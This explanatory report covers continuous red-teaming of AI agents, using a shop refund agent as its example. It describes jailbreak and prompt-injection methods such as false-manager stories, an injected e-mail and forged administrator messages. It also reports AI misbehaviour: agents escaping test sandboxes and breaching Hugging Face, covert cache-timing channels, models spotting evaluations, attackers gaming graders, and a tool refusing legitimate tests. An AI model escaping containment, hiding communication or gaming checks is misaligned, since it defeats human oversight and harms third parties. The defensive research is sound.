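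Of the models tested as coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with security tasks that were harmless or could serve either attackers or defenders, and it refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards that protect the released product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and a new classifier checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The low refusal rate is a weakness in the model, but it doesn't measure how often malicious requests succeed against the released product.

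Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5, and had reported the same for Fable 5.1 three weeks earlier. It names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators of Opus 5.5. METR's summary provides no independent evidence about jailbreaks, because it covers AI research and does not assess the model's alignment.

The Astra card separates fixed attacks from adaptive ones. For the fixed set, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that the earlier models were bound to score worse. OpenAI says elsewhere that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such gains call for caution, because in CAISI's experiment Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also improved against old attacks before new ones defeated it.

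OpenAI took some precautions against this. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker not used to train Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that change their approach over several turns, which it also kept out of training. Astra passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the right measure of safety against a persistent user, and Astra did better on it than earlier models. The tests still covered only the model, without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in production.

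How well Astra appears to resist prompt injection depends heavily on the measure. In OpenAI's own tests, it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions, which is close to what a dishonest customer does. The 99.79% figure is an average per query. If the tries were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may have become better at resisting GPT-Red than at resisting people.

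Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions, gave a less favorable result. It counted an attack as successful if any of up to 15 attempts worked. The estimated success rate was 8.5% against a version of Astra with safeguards and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. The two tests used different attacks, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's rate is too low, but it suggests that a shop shouldn't plan around the 99.79% figure.

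Release tests also predict behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo tested whether the model misbehaves of its own accord, and a model might react differently to a jailbreak. Still, a model that recognises a test could refuse an attack there and comply with the same attack from a customer.

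OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by simulating a deployment from past work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of the results for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A third model, asked to tell the simulated records from the real ones, mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% for the several models in the original traffic.

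OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company. Its staff were trying to get work done, so the simulation can't forecast how Astra will respond to people trying to jailbreak it. OpenAI could run a similar simulation on conversations in which real users attacked earlier models. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, so it could compare that simulation's forecast with the attacks that succeed after launch. Repeating this comparison across several models would show how well release tests predict later failures.

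## What continuous testing consists of

A shop that keeps testing its refund agent after launch needs a routine that its staff can repeat whenever something changes. One round could go as follows:

1. The testers list every tool the agent can call, what each tool can change, and whom its misuse would harm. The refund tool can cost the shop money, and the look-up tool can expose a customer's address. They work from the software's actual permissions, because the agent may have access that nobody meant to give it.
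2. They choose attack goals that a program can check. "Make the agent misbehave" is too vague, but payment records can settle whether a refund went to a card that didn't pay for the order.
3. They write or collect attacks for each goal, including false roles, gradual conversations and frauds spread over several chats. They add ordinary requests from honest customers, so that they will notice if a repair makes the agent refuse too much.
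4. They run everything on a copy of the deployed system. The copy has the same model, instructions, tools, filters and memory, but it uses invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The testers reset its records after each attack so that one attack's refunds don't affect the next.
5. They grade the full record of each attack, including messages, tool calls and changes to the database.
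6. They check the apparent successes by hand and rank the real ones by the harm done, how often the attack works and how easily someone else could copy it. A way to read any customer's address comes before a $45 refund that works once in 100 tries.
7. Someone takes charge of each finding and decides where to repair it. If the agent paid a false manager, the shop could make the payment software ignore approvals that the model fills in, add a line to the instructions, or ask the model's supplier for help.
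8. The testers rerun the attack that led to the repair, along with reworded versions of it. They then rerun the attacks from earlier rounds and the honest requests, since a repair can bring back an old failure or turn away real customers.
9. The shop releases the new version to a small share of customers and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back.
10. Staff collect new attacks from blocked tool calls, disputed refunds, reports by customers and researchers, and public forums. They remove personal details and save the attacks for the next round.

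The shop should start a new round when it changes the model, the instructions, a tool, a permission or a filter, when an attack succeeds against a real account, or when someone publishes a jailbreak that might work on the agent. Testing on a fixed date, such as the first of each month, also catches changes that a supplier made without announcing them. Small changes don't need all ten steps. After editing a sentence in the instructions, the shop can rerun its old attacks automatically. Adding a gift-card tool does require all ten steps, because it creates new ways to lose money.

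### Where the attacks come from

The shop can get its attacks from several sources, which differ in what they cost and what they are likely to find.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid specialists | High for each hour of work | Deep, but on few goals | High if they see only what a customer sees |
| Public contests | Prizes, and the work of building safe test environments | Very many attempts at the organisers' scenarios | Real people in a simulated setting |
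| Bounties | Payment for accepted findings, and staff to check reports | Whatever participants try within the rules | High if the target matches the real product |
| Fixed test sets | Low, and cheap to rerun | Known attacks only | Falls as attackers change their methods |
| Attacker models | High to train, low to run | Many variations, mostly of the kinds they know | Depends on what the model may see and change |

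Specialists are probably the best people to write a false-manager story. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who builds automated attack tools, told Help Net Security in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that skilled people still do better at social engineering that depends heavily on context, and against new kinds of target with little history of attacks. But they are too expensive to hire after every small change.

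Contests spread the work over many more people. On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with its largest competition so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The competition covers indirect prompt injection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants in the public Arena attack models that have safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes on models without safeguards, for vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

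The original Arena opened in 2024, when most targets were chatbots, and its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill. The Arena's community still has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them engaged. The shortage may matter less when testing for jailbreaks by customers. Someone can lie to the refund agent without building a web page or hiding text in an image, so the shop could still recruit testers with no technical background.

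A bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report, and its rules determine what they look for. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of safety classifiers that it had not yet released. It wanted jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a trick that worked on only one question didn't qualify. The programme was invitation-only so that staff could answer reports quickly. It ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic began another for the newly released Claude Opus 4.

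A shop could instead pay a bounty to anyone who gets the agent to issue a refund on its forbidden list, even if the trick works only in a narrow case. It should run the bounty on the test copy. If it invited people to attack the live agent, a thief could claim to be a participant, and staff would have to work out which false refunds were tests.

Fixed test sets are most useful for regression testing, because testers can run the same attacks on the old and new versions of an agent. Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, reads the tests from a configuration file, sends the attacks and grades the replies automatically. The file makes a round of tests easy to repeat, but a good result on old attacks is weak evidence that the agent will resist new ones, as CAISI's experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

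An attacker model can write new attacks and revise them after each refusal. Some attacker models only follow written instructions, while others improve through training. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier attacker models often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a higher count of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

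### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's December 2025 post on its Atlas browser agent is the fullest published account of a company using an attacker model on a deployed agent. The attacks it describes are all indirect prompt injections.

OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI chose this method partly because the harmful tasks are long. A bank transfer may take the agent dozens of steps, and the attacker gets feedback on whether the attack worked only at the end.

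While it is still reasoning, the attacker can also send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across the planted text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result. The attacker can find where the agent became suspicious, change that part of the draft and run the simulation again. It repeats this several times before it submits a final attack.

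In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent found the e-mail, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed against it, and it released one such version to all Atlas users. Its engineers also read records of successful attacks to find and fix weaknesses elsewhere in the system, such as in the monitoring or the safety instructions. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process.

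OpenAI's post doesn't report success rates, how many attacks the company found, how much computing power the attacker used, or how long a repair took to reach users. Repair time is especially important for continuous testing because users remain exposed until they receive the repaired version. The post shows that the company completed at least one cycle, but not how quickly or thoroughly.

#### GPT-Red

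*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in July, describes a newer attacker in more detail. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, trains at the same time as the models it attacks. In each exercise, the defending model does an ordinary task, such as a document search, and GPT-Red can change one part of what the defender reads. GPT-Red is given a goal, such as making the defender upload private data, then tries drafts on the defender and submits its best one. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't control.

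The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender receives one if it resists and finishes its task. If finishing the task weren't required, the defender could learn to stay safe by doing nothing. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop producing rewards and GPT-Red has to find others.

In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders made them look for the particular weaknesses of each. Attacks that had beaten one of nine models didn't always work on the other eight, so a shop can't assume that attacks collected from one supplier's model will be a good test of another's.

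The group also compared two attackers that had the same number of tries at direct prompt injection. One made independent attempts, while the other could read the results of its earlier attempts and revise. The second attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. This supports the view that persistent users benefit from learning what went wrong as well as from extra chances.

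OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of the same work, reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios in a test of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Practice on the target explains part of the gap. Without special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to submit one untested attack, and much better when it could try drafts on the target first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

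OpenAI's test on a vending machine is closer to the refund agent. An AI agent runs the machine in OpenAI's office, talks to customers through a messaging service, and can set prices and order stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The attack forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is in effect the same trick as the false manager, although software can check forged details more easily than a story. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

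OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The work covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, including some spread over several turns. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its best results therefore concern prompt injection and are weaker evidence about a customer who gradually persuades an agent. They also come mostly from models in test settings, so they don't fill the gaps in the account of Atlas.

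### What cheaper tools can do

Few organizations could train their own GPT-Red, but free tools can automate parts of the cycle. PyRIT, Microsoft's open red-teaming toolkit, uses one model to attack another over many turns, scores the replies and stores every exchange. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found it strong at running multi-turn conversations, keeping logs and repeating tests exactly. Developers can set PyRIT to run whenever they change their software.

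PyRIT's main weakness is that it reads only text. It can ask an agent to misuse a tool and score the written answer, but it can't observe whether the agent called the tool or changed its memory. For example, it could pose as a manager in 100 conversations with the refund agent and record 100 refusals, even if some of the refunds went through. Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that this is a real risk. To detect this, the shop would have to connect PyRIT to its payment records, which the Alliance describes as work outside the tool's current scope.

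The Alliance rates PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for basic red teaming, 80% for testing what an agent writes under attack, and 40% for checking what the agent does. These percentages are the Alliance's own ratings, not measured detection rates. The Alliance also notes that PyRIT has no official attack library and needs an expert to choose the attacker model, since many models refuse to write attacks.

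The security company Dreadnode tried to automate more of the expert's work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. The company used it on Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. In about three hours, and without the operator writing any code, the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals, using 7,727 trials. The attacks were jailbreaks by a user, some with false roles and some spread over several turns, and most of the goals were to elicit harmful text rather than harmful actions.

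At that speed, a small company could test after every change. But the study provides little evidence of how good the tests were. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited set of attacks and goals, that a full assessment would take days, and that they didn't compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. Their claim to reduce weeks of work to hours is therefore based on their experience, not on a controlled comparison. Help Net Security adds that success against this model provides little evidence about today's leading ones.

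Safety training can also make the testing tool refuse legitimate work. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refused to prepare legitimate tests because the model behind it classified the goal as harmful. A company that relies on such a tool could end up testing its most dangerous topics least. It should therefore record every attack the tool refused to run and not count that attack's goal as tested.

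Faster attacks also give people more findings to review. The three-hour run produced 232 findings that the software rated critical. Help Net Security expects that the scarce skill will be judging which of several hundred findings are real risks for a particular product and which come from scoring mistakes.

### When the grader is wrong

The Dreadnode study shows why the scoring needs checking. It reports an 85% success rate, based on 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but its results list 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The other 152 findings match the number that the software rated as low severity, so they appear to be refusals that still scored high enough to count. A better measure of how often the model gave forbidden help is the 62% of attacks that produced a full or partial jailbreak, or 59.5% for full jailbreaks alone.

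Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers. If it misclassifies a vague reply as useful instructions, it may count a weak attack as a success and stop searching for a better one. Using a different model as the grader would reduce this risk, though both models could make the same error.

Training an attacker model makes grader error worse, because an attacker rewarded by a faulty grader will learn to exploit the fault. Wallace and colleagues saw this happen. For example, in one exercise where the defender had to avoid certain symbols, the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. They describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks of their attackers. In their jailbreak exercises, they also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer would give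 the user nothing new.

Even a good grader produces mostly false alarms when real successes are rare. Suppose the shop runs 770 attacks and 1% truly succeed, which is about eight. A grader that catches 95% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will flag about seven real successes and 15 false ones. People can easily check 22 records and should do so before anyone changes the agent. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from a 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, its grader recorded one success, which inspection showed was a mistake.

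Testers should check a random sample of the attacks the grader marked as failed, as well as the records it flagged, because it may have missed some successful attacks. They can also test the grader on cases with known outcomes, such as one where the agent completes a refund and then politely refuses the request. If the grader marks that attack as failed, it is scoring the agent's reply without accounting for the refund.

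### How many runs a comparison needs

After a change, the shop wants to know whether the agent has become easier to attack. Suppose attacks used to succeed 1% of the time and the testers want to notice a rise to 3%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when nothing has changed (the significance level), and they want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (the power). The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

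*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 764. A slightly more exact formula gives 768, so the shop needs about 770 runs of each version, or 1,540 in total. With 100 runs of each, it would expect one success before the change and three after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

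Detecting smaller changes takes far more runs. The shop would need about 2,300 runs per version to notice a rise from 1% to 2%, but only about 60 to notice a rise from 10% to 30%. It helps to keep attacks that succeed some of the time, because they reveal a change in far fewer runs than attacks that almost always fail. A set chosen this way can show whether the agent got better or worse, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary attackers will succeed.

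Grader errors increase the number of runs needed. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of runs as failures and nobody checks the flags, the measured rates rise to about 3% and 5%, and the shop needs roughly 1,550 runs per version, twice as many as without the errors. Checking the flagged records by hand costs less than doing the extra runs.

The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the testers run 77 attacks ten times each, they still have only 77 different attacks, and a few that always work could decide the result. Sending the same attacks to both versions makes the comparison fairer, but the testers should then compare the results attack by attack, which needs a different formula.

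At the pace of the Dreadnode run, 1,540 trials would take a little over half an hour. An agent that looks up orders and waits for payment software would be slower, but the trials could still finish overnight. No shop could pay specialists to run them by hand after each change, so automated attacks are the practical way to compare versions, while people look for attacks that the automated ones miss.

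None of this applies to a single serious failure. If one run reveals a stranger's address, the testers should fix the cause without waiting for 770 more runs.

### Keeping the tests from doing harm

A successful test attack on a live agent does real damage. When GPT-Red attacked the vending machine, only a few snacks and one customer's order were at stake. The same test on a shop's live agent could make it pay out money, email customers, or save false notes in its memory that affect later decisions. The test would also fill the monitoring records with attacks that staff might mistake for a real campaign.

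Some live testing is still useful, because the copy may differ from the real system in ways nobody noticed. The shop can limit the risk by using its own accounts and cards, capping the amounts, and telling its fraud staff when the test will run. A $1 refund to the wrong shop-owned card shows the same weakness as a $180 refund.

A test copy is safe only if the agent can't get out of it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test used a previously unknown bug to escape their test environment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user had jailbroken the agents, but red teaming carries a similar danger because testers give a capable model a harmful goal and often the tools to pursue it. GPT-Red, for example, can write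 and run its own programs.

OpenAI monitored far more of its tests afterwards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that examines tool use in training and test runs and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. Staff must pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

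To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. In the original incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it built the system, so a new case in September is better evidence. A model in training had already reached the live internet through a configuration error when the monitoring flagged it, but the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

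OpenAI has since moved its training and most of its testing offline. Its agents use stored copies of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of problem they found: escapes from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. In one case, agents passed messages by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load, which a tester who checked only the network connections would have missed.

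OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but outsiders haven't confirmed all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded that isolation alone isn't enough for highly capable models.

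Gray Swan takes similar precautions with the Arena. Kahn reports that the company and outside testers try to break out of the Arena's simulated environments, and that the company watches for signs of escape during contests. The rules require a person to be in charge of each agent and bar participants who ignore an agent that runs out of control.

A refund agent is much less likely to break out of its copy than a model built for cybersecurity work. The greater risk for the shop is an ordinary mistake, such as a copied settings file that still contains the password to the real payment system. The copy should have its own passwords, which work nowhere else, and no connection to the live customer database. The shop should also store the test records where neither the agent nor the attacker model can change them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes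 guidelines in which OpenAI recommends this precaution for training. Before the first attack, a tester can ask the copy for a legitimate refund and check that no money leaves the shop's bank account.

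## Whether repairs hold against new attacks

Suppose the shop's testers get a false refund by posing as a regional manager, and the shop retrains its agent to refuse. The next tester poses as an auditor. If the agent refuses again, the repair has made it harder to attack in general. If it grants the refund, the repair blocks only the manager story, and the shop could go on blocking stories one at a time for years without being any safer from a customer with a new one.

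The shop can't learn which of these has happened by rerunning the manager attack. It needs to test with attacks that played no part in the repair, and record how much effort they took. Published results from such tests are mixed. In one study of indirect prompt injection, agents retrained on more attacks were no harder to hijack. Work on jailbreaks has found that repairs can also stop attacks the developers hadn't seen.

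### More attacks, but no better defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, examined a common routine in which developers run an automated attacker against an agent, keep every attack that works and retrain the agent on the collection. All the attacks were indirect prompt injections. The group started with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, designed their tool to expose weak defences, not to generate training data for a defender.

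PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. retrained a separate copy of the model on each set of injections, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks using three attacks not used in the training. One attack used fixed text, and the other two rewrote their injections after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task.

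The table shows how many tasks, out of 40, were hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks. The group retrained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation, in which the model learns to copy what it did on the same task without an injection. The last column is for PIPETTE, the tool the group built in response to these results.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
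|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The main result is the 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons, the two older tools differ by only one or two tasks, and one of those differences favours PISmith. Even the gap of eight could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if both copies were equally vulnerable and the results were independent. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions, the group would have needed about 88 tasks per copy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

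The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Testing all 420 available tasks could have taken 209,160 runs for each defence, so the group chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore don't estimate how often injections succeed in general. The copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed fewer ordinary tasks, 53 of 97 compared with 59, so it may have resisted some attacks because it did less overall.

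This is weak evidence that a larger collection of attacks makes an agent worse, but stronger evidence that PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit.

#### Why the extra attacks didn't help

He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few techniques. A tool earns a reward for each successful attack, so once it finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, reusing it on other tasks is the easiest way to earn more. Both tools also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker satisfied this measure by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist a few techniques and remain vulnerable to the rest.

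To test this explanation, the group had a language model describe the techniques in each successful attack and condensed the descriptions into a list. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the list explained attacks the tool had never produced. The score should rise as a tool discovers more techniques. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama. PISmith's stopped rising, or fell, after the first two of nine measurements. The group hasn't checked the scoring model against human judgement, and doesn't claim that a narrow range of techniques is the only cause of the weaker defence.

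### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for techniques that it hasn't used before:

*r* = *s* · (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is the score for how fully the known techniques explain it. A reworded old attack has an *E* close to 1, so it earns almost no extra reward, while a working attack that uses a new technique earns close to 1. Multiplying by *s* ensures that failed attacks earn none of this reward, however new they are. The group updates the list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker gains nothing by returning to a technique it dropped.

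PIPETTE's collection against Qwen3-4B was the largest of all, with 8,299 injections, and the agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in all four comparisons. So a large collection does not hurt training if it is varied. But the collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled their attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

PIPETTE changes the defender's training too. Before each action, the agent reasons about whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on each token it writes, based on comparing the token's probability when the model is told to ignore the injection with its probability when told to obey it. A pass-or-fail score gives zero to both an agent that obeyed the attacker and one that resisted but gave up on the user's task, although the two need different corrections.

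This training cut the average success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.5% for Qwen3-4B, from 13.5% to 0.4% for Llama and from 47.3% to 2.2% for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Attackers that could rewrite their injections succeeded more often. On the 40 hard tasks, the stronger of two such attackers hijacked the original GPT-OSS-20B 37 times and the retrained version four times. Its hijacks fell from 28 to two for Qwen3.6-27B and from seven to one for Llama.

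These attackers ran on a small model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE's defence. A better-equipped attacker might break more tasks, as better-equipped attackers did against other defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. PIPETTE also completed only one round, before deployment, in which the group attacked the original model and then retrained it. A weakness that exists only in the retrained model would have gone unnoticed. A second round might be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from.

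PIPETTE's defence, like CaMeL, would do little to stop a lying customer, because the customer himself asks for the refund to a new card. But the advice about variety probably applies to the shop too. If its testers write 50 versions of the false-manager story, they should count them as one technique and spend the next hour on a different one.

### Repairs that stopped other jailbreaks

The idea of repairing a system from a few examples goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024), which proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly to each, since attackers will keep trying. In its best-known method, a language model writes variations on the few attacks the company has seen, and developers train a safety classifier on those variations. On the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of jailbreaks both like and unlike the examples, but modestly increased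 refusals of harmless requests.

In this study the variations were important for stopping new attacks, whereas in He and colleagues' study thousands of rewordings seemed to add little. The two results are compatible because a classifier can't identify which features of an attack matter from a single example, so variations help it recognise the technique. By the thousandth variation, it has little left to learn about that technique and has learned nothing about others. The studies also tested different defences, one a classifier that blocks jailbreaks and the other an agent that must ignore an injection and keep working.

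#### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested repairs for much longer, with thousands of hours of red teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two safety classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The developers write rules for which content is allowed and forbidden, and a language model generates training examples from these rules. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to deploy.

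Further testing revealed two ways around the pair of classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which couldn't see the request, didn't recognize the answer as harmful. Both attacks worked because each classifier read only part of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request.

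Later versions need less compute. In a two-stage version, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The final version, built for production, screens traffic first with a probe, a simple calculation on the activations the model already produces, and passes on about 5.5%.

Red teamers tried to get all four systems to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

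| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (original pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

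(The group built its own version of the original pair for this comparison, which is why its refusal rate differs from the 0.38% reported in 2025.)

Four attacks on the original pair got answers to all eight questions, taking 27 hours each on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. No one got all eight answers in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version.

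The newer systems seem harder to break than the original pair. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them over a combined 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. These counts are too low to rank the newer systems reliably. At the two-stage version's rate, testers would have expected fewer than two vulnerabilities in the production version, and they found one. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the group changed the questions and bounty rules for the two-stage version. Experts outside the bounty programme also built universal jailbreaks for that version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

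This is still the best published evidence that a repair can make later jailbreaks harder. The developers fixed a cause that two kinds of attack shared, and testers who were free to invent other kinds then succeeded less often. The equivalent for the shop would be to make the payment software reject any approval that the model fills in, which would block both the false manager and the false auditor attacks.

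Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% when they wrapped the questions in one jailbreak, and to 49% with another. This loss of ability makes a jailbroken model less useful for weapons work. It would probably protect the shop less, because even a much weaker model can issue a refund.

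### The UK institute's record of attack times

Several companies have let the same government experts attack their systems, which gives a rough way to compare them over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long it took an expert to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in each of two leading systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes in the first system, using a weakness that was already public, but more than seven hours in the second, where the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

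The institute attributes the progress to a combination of changes by companies: new safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more work on finding universal jailbreaks and repairing them quickly. Only the last is continuous testing, and how much it contributed can't be determined from the record. The institute also compares two different systems, which it doesn't name, rather than one system before and after its repairs.

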